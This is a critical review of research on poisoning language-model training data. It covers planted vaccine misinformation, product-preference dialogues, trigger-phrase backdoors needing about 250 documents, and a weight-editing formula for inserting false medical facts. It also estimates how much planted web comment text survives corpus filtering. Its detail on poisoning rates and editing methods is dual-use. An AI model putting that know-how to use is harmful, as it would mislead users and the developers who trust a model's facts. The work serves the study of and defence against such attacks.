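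The evidence for harm at 0.001 per cent is therefore suggestive but weak. On these figures, more than nine in ten passages from the poisoned model were not harmful, even with prompts that invited talk of danger, whereas Tangermann's headline says the whole model becomes compromised.

### The planted share of a topic

As with the medical claims in Dolma, the planted misinformation's share of the whole corpus probably matters less than its share of the text on the same topic. Most of The Pile, including its computer code and film subtitles, is not about vaccines.

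TechSpot reports that The Pile contains over 14 million references to the 60 concepts, an average of about 233,000 per concept. The researchers' counts varied widely, with terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure the most frequent and the names of particular medications among the rarest. The same number of planted articles would make up a far larger share of the text on a rarely mentioned drug than of the text on high blood pressure.

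These counts can be roughly compared with the amount of planted text. At four bytes a token, The Pile holds about 200 billion tokens, so the 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on around 15 per cent of it, including perhaps 35,000 references to an average concept. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the training data for a model of this size included 314 million planted tokens. The articles for one field ran to about 30 million tokens, so each article appeared roughly ten times. False articles about each attacked concept therefore appeared about 52,000 times in training, compared with the 35,000 genuine references to an average concept, many of them in passing. The two poisoning rates are shares of all training tokens. TechSpot describes them as shares of the relevant information, but the planted share of that information was much higher.

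The vaccine experiment used a much smaller dose. If vaccines came up as often as an average concept, the larger models, which saw about half of The Pile, would have seen about 117,000 references to them. The 2,000 planted articles would then be 1.7 per cent of the documents on the topic, well over a thousand times the advertised rate. Vaccines probably came up more often than that, which would make the share lower. But most pages that mention vaccines take no position on whether they are dangerous, and the planted share would be higher among those that do.

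The density of the planted articles was also close to that of vaccine misinformation already on the web. Jia and colleagues estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma support a link between vaccines and autism, which works out to 2,000 per 100 billion tokens, the same as for the planted articles. The "clean" model's training data therefore almost certainly contained some vaccine misinformation already, and the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

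The share of misinformation within a topic also affects whether the result scales to larger corpora. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate keeps the poisoned share at 0.001 per cent, so it holds only if the required number of documents grows with the corpus. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue instead that success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their proportion, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites evidence that a few documents suffice whatever the size of the corpus. Both positions may be right about different attacks. If an attacker invents a trigger, a phrase that sets off a planted behaviour, no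 other text competes with it however large the corpus grows. Misinformation about vaccines, however, competes with genuine pages on the subject, which become more numerous as the corpus grows.

The direct test would be to vary the amount of genuine text on a concept while holding the planted text fixed, which Alber and colleagues did not do. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) comes nearer to it. In that experiment, existing models were pretrained further on paired true and false versions of the same facts, in varying proportions. When between half and all of the text was false, more than 55 per cent of the models' answers flipped from the true version to the false one. The answers flipped abruptly during training, and general performance did not collapse. This supports the idea that planted text can overwrite a fact, but the proportions of false text were closer to those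 in the 1 per cent models than to those in the vaccine experiment. Text added late in training may also have more influence than text scattered through it, so the experiment does not replicate the 0.001 per cent result. Carew lists the use of a single training corpus as a significant limitation of the original study, and that objection still applies.

### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. Two of these, MedQA (1,273 test questions) and MedMCQA (4,183), take their questions from licensing and entrance examinations. PubMedQA (500) has questions about the findings of research papers, and the other two are small medical sections of a general test called MMLU.

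The damage stayed hidden partly because of how the tests were scored. The model didn't write any text. Instead, the researchers computed the probability of each listed option, averaged it over every order in which the options could appear, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. A model can rank the right option first and still invent a risk when it writes freely from the prompt "vaccine dangers". The planted falsehood may also not be among the options.

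The attack was also too narrow to change an average score noticeably. Suppose that 20 of MedQA's 1,273 questions concern vaccines and that poisoning makes a model get five more of them wrong. Its score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, while the standard error of a score around 30 per cent is about 1.3 points. PubMedQA is even less suited to detecting the attack, because it supplies the research abstract with the question, and a model can find the answer there without relying on what it learned in training.

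An evaluator who suspected a particular falsehood could write questions about it. But a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted has no reason to ask about one drug rather than any of thousands of others.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers first tried ordinary remedies. They put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine before each prompt, and separately added the most similar abstract from a collection of 23 million. Neither significantly reduced harmful output from the model poisoned at 0.001 per cent. Fine-tuning a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not help significantly either.

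These failures are weak evidence that the damage is hard to undo. The models had no instruction tuning, so there was little reason to expect them to follow instructions. The search for abstracts returned only nine different ones. The tests may also have been too small. With 170 passages from each model, a remedy that halved the harm from 7.2 to 3.6 per cent would typically not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

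Their main proposal leaves the model as it is and checks its output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. They used a version of BIOS cut down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships. Each entry is a triplet that links two concepts, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease.

Alber and colleagues' supplement gives the example "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". GPT-4 first extracts the triplet "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke" from the sentence. A small language model trained on PubMed searches then converts each part into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program looks for the closest entries in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program discards the approximate ones. The closest candidate for the aspirin sentence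 is "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", which is not in the graph, so the program would normally mark it false. But a separate step has detected the "not", so the program reverses the result and accepts the sentence as true.

The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, its recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

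F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The supplement also gives the accuracy, 78.1 per cent, and from these figures one can work out how the check treated harmless passages. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 0.081h of them and raised false alarms on 0.919h × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.225h. Together these are the 21.9 per cent of passages that it got wrong, so h is about 0.715. For every 1,000 passages, that gives:

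| | Flagged | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (715) | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless (285) | 161 | 124 |

The check flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of 83.4 per cent on the same test, only slightly below the check's 85.7. The headline figures look good largely because most of the test passages were harmful.

In use, most answers would not be harmful. If 7 per cent of a model's answers were harmful and the same error rates held, the check would catch 64 of the 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, but would also flag about 525 harmless ones. Only about one warning in nine would be correct, so clinicians would probably soon learn to ignore the check.

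Many of the false alarms must come from gaps in the graph, because the program treats whatever is missing as false. When the researchers tried another database, UMLS, they found no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The program would also reject a newly discovered treatment that the graph lacks. It could accept an outdated one, because BIOS draws its relationships from PubMed's papers and abstracts, which may still describe that treatment.

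Some dangerous answers do not fit into a triplet. The relationship "may treat" can link a drug to a disease, but it cannot record the dose, the patient's age or the length of treatment. An answer that leaves out a vital warning contains no false triplet. GPT-4 also has instructions to omit relationships that are too vague, so the program might find nothing to check in a passage that frightens readers by insinuation.

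NYU Langone points out that the method works with any language model and gives reasons that a person can inspect, which are advantages over having a second model judge the answers. But the method screens only the model's answers. The false articles stay in the training data and their effect stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets the harmful output.

### Changing a fact in the weights

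An attacker who has the model itself can add misinformation without planting any documents. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing about 1.1 per cent of a finished model's weights. They worked with four open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, one of which, GPT-J, had been pretrained on The Pile.

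Their method treats one layer of the model as a memory. A subject such as insulin produces a vector k, the key, and the layer's weight matrix W turns it into another vector, Wk, which carries what the model associates with insulin. The attacker first finds a vector v′ that makes the model complete "Insulin is a common medication that treats" with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead of "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). The change to the matrix is then

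ΔW = (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys vary. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v′ − Wk, so the edited layer returns exactly v′ for insulin. The use of C is meant to keep the effect on other subjects small.

Han and colleagues tested this on 1,025 facts. The false completion became much more probable, even when they reworded the prompt, and the models used the false facts in longer answers. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. In a separate test, an edited Llama 3 and the original gave different answers to 36 per cent of questions from the US medical licensing examination, though some of the edited model's changed answers may have been correct.

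Both studies found that a model can acquire false medical facts without doing worse on general tests. But an edit sets the association directly, whatever the corpus contained, so its success doesn't indicate how many false pages would produce the same result. Han and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which they liken to data poisoning, and found that editing worked better. However, they fine-tuned finished models on the chosen false statements, whereas a planted web page competes with all the other text in pretraining.

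The attacks also require different defences. A poisoner only has to get text into the corpus, while an editor needs the model's weights and a way to pass off the altered copy as genuine. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a model's hash, a short code computed from its weights, with that of the official release. This would detect edits made after release but not poisoned training data, because the official release would contain the false facts too.

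## Planted claims about companies, from web page to trained chatbot

The medical models never went through post-training, so their results don't show whether a planted claim would still affect a finished chatbot. A few months earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had tested this with commercially valuable claims. They planted dialogues in which an assistant always prefers one company's product to a rival's, such as HP printers to Epson printers. Then they turned the trained models into chatbots and checked whether the preference remained.

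### One hundred comparisons in 0.1 per cent of the tokens

The researchers trained five models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma. They scattered the planted dialogues at random through the data, where they made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The dialogues covered 50 comparisons between products, with the favoured product chosen at random, and 50 between facts, where the planted answer was always false (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest). GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers for each comparison, of which 40 went into the training data and 10 were used for testing.

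The rate of 0.1 per cent is the total for all hundred comparisons, or 100 million tokens. If the researchers divided these evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the corpus, which is close to the share in the vaccine experiment. The example dialogues that Zhang and colleagues print are around 50 tokens each, so each of the 40 dialogues on a comparison must have appeared several hundred times.

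Post-training had two steps. The researchers first tuned the models on example conversations and then used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference alignment. They assumed that whoever planted the text had no influence on this stage. To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of two answers that differ only in which name comes first:

P(answer that favours HP) > P(answer that favours Epson)

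If the inequality holds, the model prefers the planted answer on that question. The size of the effect is the percentage of questions on which the poisoned model prefers the planted answer, minus the corresponding percentage for a clean model.

After both steps, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than the clean ones did, for both products and facts. The increases in the researchers' chart are all below 25 percentage points, and the researchers found no clear relationship with model size. In one sample answer, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot said that Texas is slightly smaller than California, though it is more than one and a half times as large.

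The measure compares only two sentences, but a real chatbot can give other answers. It could assign a higher probability to the sentence favouring HP and still tell nearly every user that the choice depends on what they want to print. The increases therefore do not measure how often a chatbot would recommend the planted product. They also cannot show how much of the effect post-training removed, because the researchers give only a few sample outputs for the models before that stage.

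Zhang and colleagues' abstract also mentions that poisoning survived post-training at a much lower rate, 0.001 per cent of tokens. This result comes from a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish. They lowered the rate only for that attack, which they chose because it was the most potent. They tested claims about companies and facts at 0.1 per cent but no lower.

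### How much comment text reaches a corpus

In these experiments the planted text went straight into the training data. On the web, most of the text that outsiders add to other people's pages never gets that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it does, taking readers' comments as their main case. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with test text and ran the pages through the processing steps used for Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

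P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a sample of 181,857 pages, of which 3.4 per cent carried comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other page elements, kept 71.9 per cent of the test comments. The last figure, 5.5 per cent, is the share of pages that passed three filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of the rest. Multiplying 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent gives an overall result of 0.13 per cent, although the introduction to the same paper gives 0.15 per cent.

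Much of the loss has little to do with comments. The language filter alone removed about 60 per cent of the pages that reached it, and a developer of a multilingual model would keep many of them. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from 5.5 per cent. The filters assess whole pages, so a few dozen extra words from a reader make little difference.

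Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, most of which never enter the corpus, while the second is a share of the documents that did. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, the comparable share of the finished corpus would be roughly 0.034 × 0.719, or 2.4 per cent. However, the test comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas the whole text of a Wikipedia article comes from Wikipedia, so counting tokens would favour Wikipedia far more than counting documents. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the data for the original OLMo models at 4.3 per cent.

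The figure of 0.13 per cent is an upper limit, calculated as if somebody had added the same kind of text to every page with comments. It is not an estimate of how much planted text real corpora contain. Site owners also delete comments and block automated ones. The researchers could not see this from saved pages, and they acknowledge that it may make their estimate too high. They also acknowledge that commercial developers' crawlers and filters may give different results.

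Advertisements did not reach the corpus, because Common Crawl saves a page before they load. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers imitated this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 pages that contained a planted company comparison. The claim survived in 65.3 per cent of them. Strings of random characters, like those in the gibberish attack, survived in only 1.2 per cent of pages, and a trigger phrase in 6.7 per cent. This is unsurprising, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a page and drops meaningless text. Rewriting may therefore offer some protection against planted triggers, but it offers much less against an ordinary false sentence.

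### Before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues trained their own models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to find out what such text does to a model. Each was trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 52 billion for the largest. The researchers reused three pairs of rival companies from Zhang and colleagues: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Each poisoned model got planted text about only one pair, so the poisoning rate here is the rate for a single claim. The researchers drew the planted text from 40 short questions with answers and tested the models on another 20.

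The test again measured the models' preference between two answers with the names swapped. A score of 50 per cent means no preference, and the clean models scored between 51 and 57. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs. "Base" is the pretrained model, and "tuned" is the same model after instruction tuning on data without planted text.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
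| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the planted text shifted every base model by about 20 points. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

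The retained percentages are less stable than they appear. At the two lower rates, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 18 and 21 per cent, above the 15 per cent that the researchers quote. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs, so each answer is worth 1.7 points, and a remaining shift of 2 or 3 points might reflect just one or two answers. The remaining shifts themselves are a safer measure. In the two largest models none exceeds 3.3 points, and planting a hundred times as much text changed them by less than one point.

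Some of this drop may come from a change of layout rather than from tuning, because the researchers questioned each base model in the same layout as its planted text but questioned the tuned models in a chat format. They also compared three layouts for the planted text at the 0.1 per cent rate: a transcript between a user and an assistant, a question and answer marked Q and A, and plain text without labels. In the largest base model, these produced shifts of 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points respectively. After tuning, the shifts were 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3. The plain text, which looks least like a chat, had left no measurable effect, which would fit the layout explanation. But in the smallest model the plain text left the largest effect, so the pattern is not consistent.

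These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a consistent bias after two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the largest model in the later study processed 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies, roughly fifty times as many as Zhang and colleagues used per comparison. The two teams used different post-training data, and one kind may be better at correcting such preferences. Applying both post-training recipes to the same poisoned base model would test this, but neither team did so.

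Even if tuning removes the preference from a chatbot, the base model still has it. Many companies and researchers download base models and do their own tuning, which would start from the full 20-point shift.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Both of these studies set the amount of planted text as a share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the amount of text, and ran every configuration from three random starting points,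 for a total of 72 models.

The researchers then added the trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much the output's perplexity rose. They regard a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's, a share about one-twentieth as large.

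In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poisoned text at rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. How often the model switched depended mainly on how many poisoned samples it had seen, and hardly on how much clean text had come between them. The number of poisoned samples also determined the outcome when they fine-tuned finished chatbots to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

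Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The researchers did not test whether either pretraining attack survives realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents. It probably does, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that at poisoning rates of 0.01 per cent or lower, a more complex triggered behaviour occurred on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after post-training.

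### Why a trigger meets no competition

Readers have taken the figure of 250 documents as a threshold for poisoning in general. Graf and colleagues use it in this way when they argue that comments could do damage. But genuine pages compete with a false claim, as they did with the vaccine articles, while nothing competes with an invented trigger. For a model that reproduces frequencies, one can calculate how much this matters. Suppose a corpus of D billion tokens contains m planted documents that give a false answer, and c genuine documents per billion tokens that give the true one. The probability of the false answer is then

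q = m / (m + cD)

For a trigger, c is zero, so q equals 1 however large D becomes. The attack can fail only if m is too small for the model to learn the pattern, as happened with 100 documents.

For a false fact, c is above zero. Suppose a corpus of 12 billion tokens has 1,000 documents with the true answer to some question. Adding 250 false ones brings q to 20 per cent. A corpus of 260 billion tokens from the same sources would have about 21,700 true documents, so the same 250 false ones would bring q to only 1.1 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent would take about 5,400 false documents.

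Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text. This plausibly explains their result for a trigger. It applies less well to a contested fact, because a model that learns faster from the false documents also learns faster from the true ones.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models this kind of competition mathematically in a simplified setting, where each training sample bears on exactly one of many unrelated items and has the same small probability of being poisoned. With many samples per item, each item ends up with about the same poisoned share, but when samples are scarce, most items get no poison and a few get a single poisoned sample. The theory assumes that poison is scattered at random, but someone promoting a claim puts all of it on one item, where the poisoned share can be thousands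 of times the overall rate.

### Planted tokens in the smallest and largest models

A fixed number of planted texts should matter less as the corpus grows, according to the argument from competition. The base models that Graf and colleagues trained allow a partial check, because their corpora differ in size by a factor of twenty. The number of planted tokens in each corpus is its size in tokens multiplied by its poisoning rate. Here are the smallest and largest models, ordered by number of planted tokens.

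| Planted tokens | Model | Poisoning rate | Shift in the base model (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than it follows the rate. At the same rate of 0.001 per cent, the large model moved almost four times as far as the small one. With half a million planted tokens, the large model moved slightly further than the small model did with a quarter of a million, although its rate was a tenth as high. The results for the three models in between lie near the same curve. So the near-constant count seems to hold, at least roughly, for claims that need no trigger.

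This counts against the prediction, but we may learn little from it about false facts. Few web pages directly deny that Citroën is better than Renault for rural roads, and comparisons of the two brands reach different conclusions. The clean models had almost no preference between the brands, so the planted text had little to overcome. A planted claim that Citroën is an Italian company would have to compete with a great many pages stating that it is French. Model size also grew with the corpus in this experiment, so faster learning in the larger models could be hiding some dilution. Separating the two effects would require training models of one size on corpora of different sizes with the same planted text, as Souly and colleagues did for their trigger.

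In the last rows of the table, between 5.2 million and 52 million planted tokens, the shift in the large model barely changed, and its score stayed near 71 per cent. A model that reproduced frequencies should have come close to 100, because the planted text would far outnumber any genuine comparisons of the two companies. The most likely reason is that the planted text lacked variety. It consisted of 40 short items for each pair, each perhaps 50 tokens long, so at the highest rate the large model processed each item about 26,000 times. It could memorise them perfectly and still be unsure about 20 questions that were worded differently. More copies would not change that, but more kinds of argument for the same company might.

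Two experiments on existing models suggest that false facts take more text to plant when they are implausible given the model's earlier training. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a false fact as true. The models typically began to assert the fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is 8 to 40 times the number that planted a trigger, and less plausible facts needed more. Reusing a smaller set of documents many times worked well for plausible facts but less well for the most implausible ones. As in the experiment with Chinese state media, the models were trained on the false text last, which gave it an advantage.

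In the second experiment, when Churina and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on false versions alone, its preferences visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens, a quarter of what the 250 trigger documents contain. The same amount of false text changed the model's preferences for some facts but not others, so a single threshold in documents or tokens is unlikely to apply to all facts.

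## Training on contradictory answers to the same question

Contradictions between web pages are common. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring up conflicting evidence. To find out why models learn some false claims instead of the true ones, researchers can train a model on equal amounts of text supporting each answer and vary only the kind of error.

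### One correct and one wrong solution to each problem

In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, both written out step by step in the same format. A solution's frequency, style and source gave no indication of whether it was correct.

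One of the problems is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In another version, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type follow the same false rule. Krestnikov calls these coherent errors. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer here is 2x + 5. Outside mathematics, people who misremember a date make random errors, while a believer in homeopathy makes coherent errors about many illnesses because the wrong answers all follow from one doctrine.

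### Why comparing two answers flatters the model

Researchers usually test such models by pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Pair accuracy can be high even if training has done nothing to favour correct solutions. Suppose that an error can take 12 forms, the average in this corpus, and that the model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error went with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution is twelve times as likely as any single wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100 per cent, but half of the solutions sampled from the model will be wrong.

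Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated for the problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.5/12), or 0.5. A model that remembered the error would put the whole 0.5 on that one wrong solution, and the share would still be 0.5. A share reliably above 0.5 therefore means that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency in the training text would explain. Calculating the share requires a complete list of possible errors, which is feasible for generated mathematics but not for most ordinary writing.

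### Random errors lose a little, coherent errors lose nothing

The table gives the averages of four training runs for each model size, in per cent. The last column includes only problems where the correct and wrong solutions have the same length.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Correct share, coherent errors of equal length |
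| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59 per cent of the probability to the correct solution. This is a modest preference, 9 points above chance, whereas pair accuracy was 37 points above chance. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution but not both, assigned 59.4 per cent to the correct solution.

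Small models spread probability over many solutions that never appeared in training, and the measure counts all of these as false, so the smaller models' low shares do not mean that they preferred wrong answers. In a related experiment, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen no wrong solutions scored only 64 per cent, whereas one with 86 million scored 99.7 per cent.

When the errors were coherent, models of all sizes were no more likely to assign the higher probability to the correct solution than to the false one. The scores just below 50 are mostly due to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to be more probable. Each problem had only one wrong solution, so the objection to pair accuracy does not apply here.

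Random and coherent errors also have different effects when they outnumber correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the largest of the four models gave it 36 per cent. With coherent errors, the models favoured the more common solution. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model rated the false solution as more probable on 72 per cent of problems. When 80 per cent followed it, that figure rose to 90 per cent.

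A user would notice the difference more than the shares suggest. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 test problems with greedy decoding. The model trained on random errors got 52.8 per cent right and the one trained on coherent errors 35.5 per cent, although each had seen as many wrong solutions as correct ones. Part of the gap arises because a model trained on random errors spreads their probability over many wrong answers, while one trained on coherent errors concentrates it on a single wrong answer.

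Common myths resemble coherent errors because most people who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck give the same account of it. If the result carries over to ordinary text, training on web text will help somewhat against scattered mistakes but very little against superstitions.

### A theory that failed its own tests

The preprint's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, so he reasoned that a model would favour the set of answers that takes less space to describe. One false rule takes about as little space as one true rule, but a model has to store thousands of random errors one by one. By this reasoning, training should favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated.

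He ran two experiments to test this. In the first, he replaced the single false rule with several and chose among them at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 per cent. An earlier version of the preprint presented this rise as its main evidence, but the correct share hardly changed, going from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The model had divided the probability it gave to errors between the two false answers, so each was less likely to outscore the correct one.

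The second experiment kept to one false rule, which added a number from a fixed list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the result of a multiplication. When the correct solution was compared with all the wrong solutions the rule could have produced, it showed no sign of a gain as the list grew, with figures of 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. It appeared to gain steadily, from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, when it was compared with only the wrong solution that appeared in training.

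Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference appears at every model size. These corrections make the remaining results more believable, though those results come from one person's experiments on artificial text.

He also reports an exception to the finding about coherent errors. When the list has one entry, the rule adds the same number every time, so the errors are fully consistent. Yet the largest of the four models assigned 55.6 per cent of the probability to the correct solution, and the smallest assigned 62.6 per cent. He has no explanation beyond noting that this rule corrupts the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution intact. Perhaps it matters that the model must work out the true product before producing the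 false one, but the experiment does not test this.

A model may also be less likely to favour a false rule that conflicts with other training text. When Krestnikov added checks against other kinds of problem to the tasks with coherent errors, pair accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to between 60 and 71 per cent. He did not measure the share for this version. If the effect is real, it would favour true claims more in subjects where facts have many consequences, such as physics, than in subjects where a false claim need not conflict with other facts.

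### When the model can predict the error

The difference between random and coherent errors could arise because a model can predict a coherent error from the problem. Krestnikov tested this on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In the unpredictable version, a program chose each wrong answer at random from about 17 possibilities. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so a model could work out which wrong answer to expect. He scored both versions against the same list of possible wrong answers, using problems that were not in the training data.

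In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9 per cent when the error was unpredictable and 43.4 per cent when it was learnable, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49 per cent. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between unpredictable and learnable errors.

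These models still gave the correct answer more probability than the falsehood, about 65 per cent when it is compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Together the two figures imply that, on a typical problem, the correct answer had about 43 per cent of the total probability, the selected wrong answer about 24 per cent, and other wrong answers the remaining third. That last third looks more like a sign of confusion than of having learned the false rule. Krestnikov acknowledges that lower confidence in the arithmetic could explain the result, and that the two versions used different problems. He had saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models, so he could not settle the question afterwards.

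### Swapping names in Wikipedia

To see whether the contrast extends to ordinary prose, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and changed the names, places, dates and numbers in them. One version replaced each item with a random one of the same kind. The other replaced each item consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Each model trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs.

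With consistent swaps, the models rated the true paragraph as more probable in 46 to 49 per cent of held-out pairs, so they again did not favour the truth. With random swaps the figure was about 70 per cent, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph contained eight replaced items, which allows so many false versions that a model that merely reproduced frequencies would rate the true paragraph as more probable in nearly every pair.

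He also tried to calculate the full share for paragraphs with a single name. There were about 2,800 possible replacements, and even a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct name 5.6 per cent of the total, so the measure does not work on text like this. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the result for coherent errors, although it lacked a proper control for length. It does not show whether models favour the truth over scattered errors in ordinary writing.

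### Frequency, style and reliable sources

Krestnikov kept frequency, style and source the same for the competing answers. Earlier studies had proposed each of these as the feature that determines which answer a model gives.

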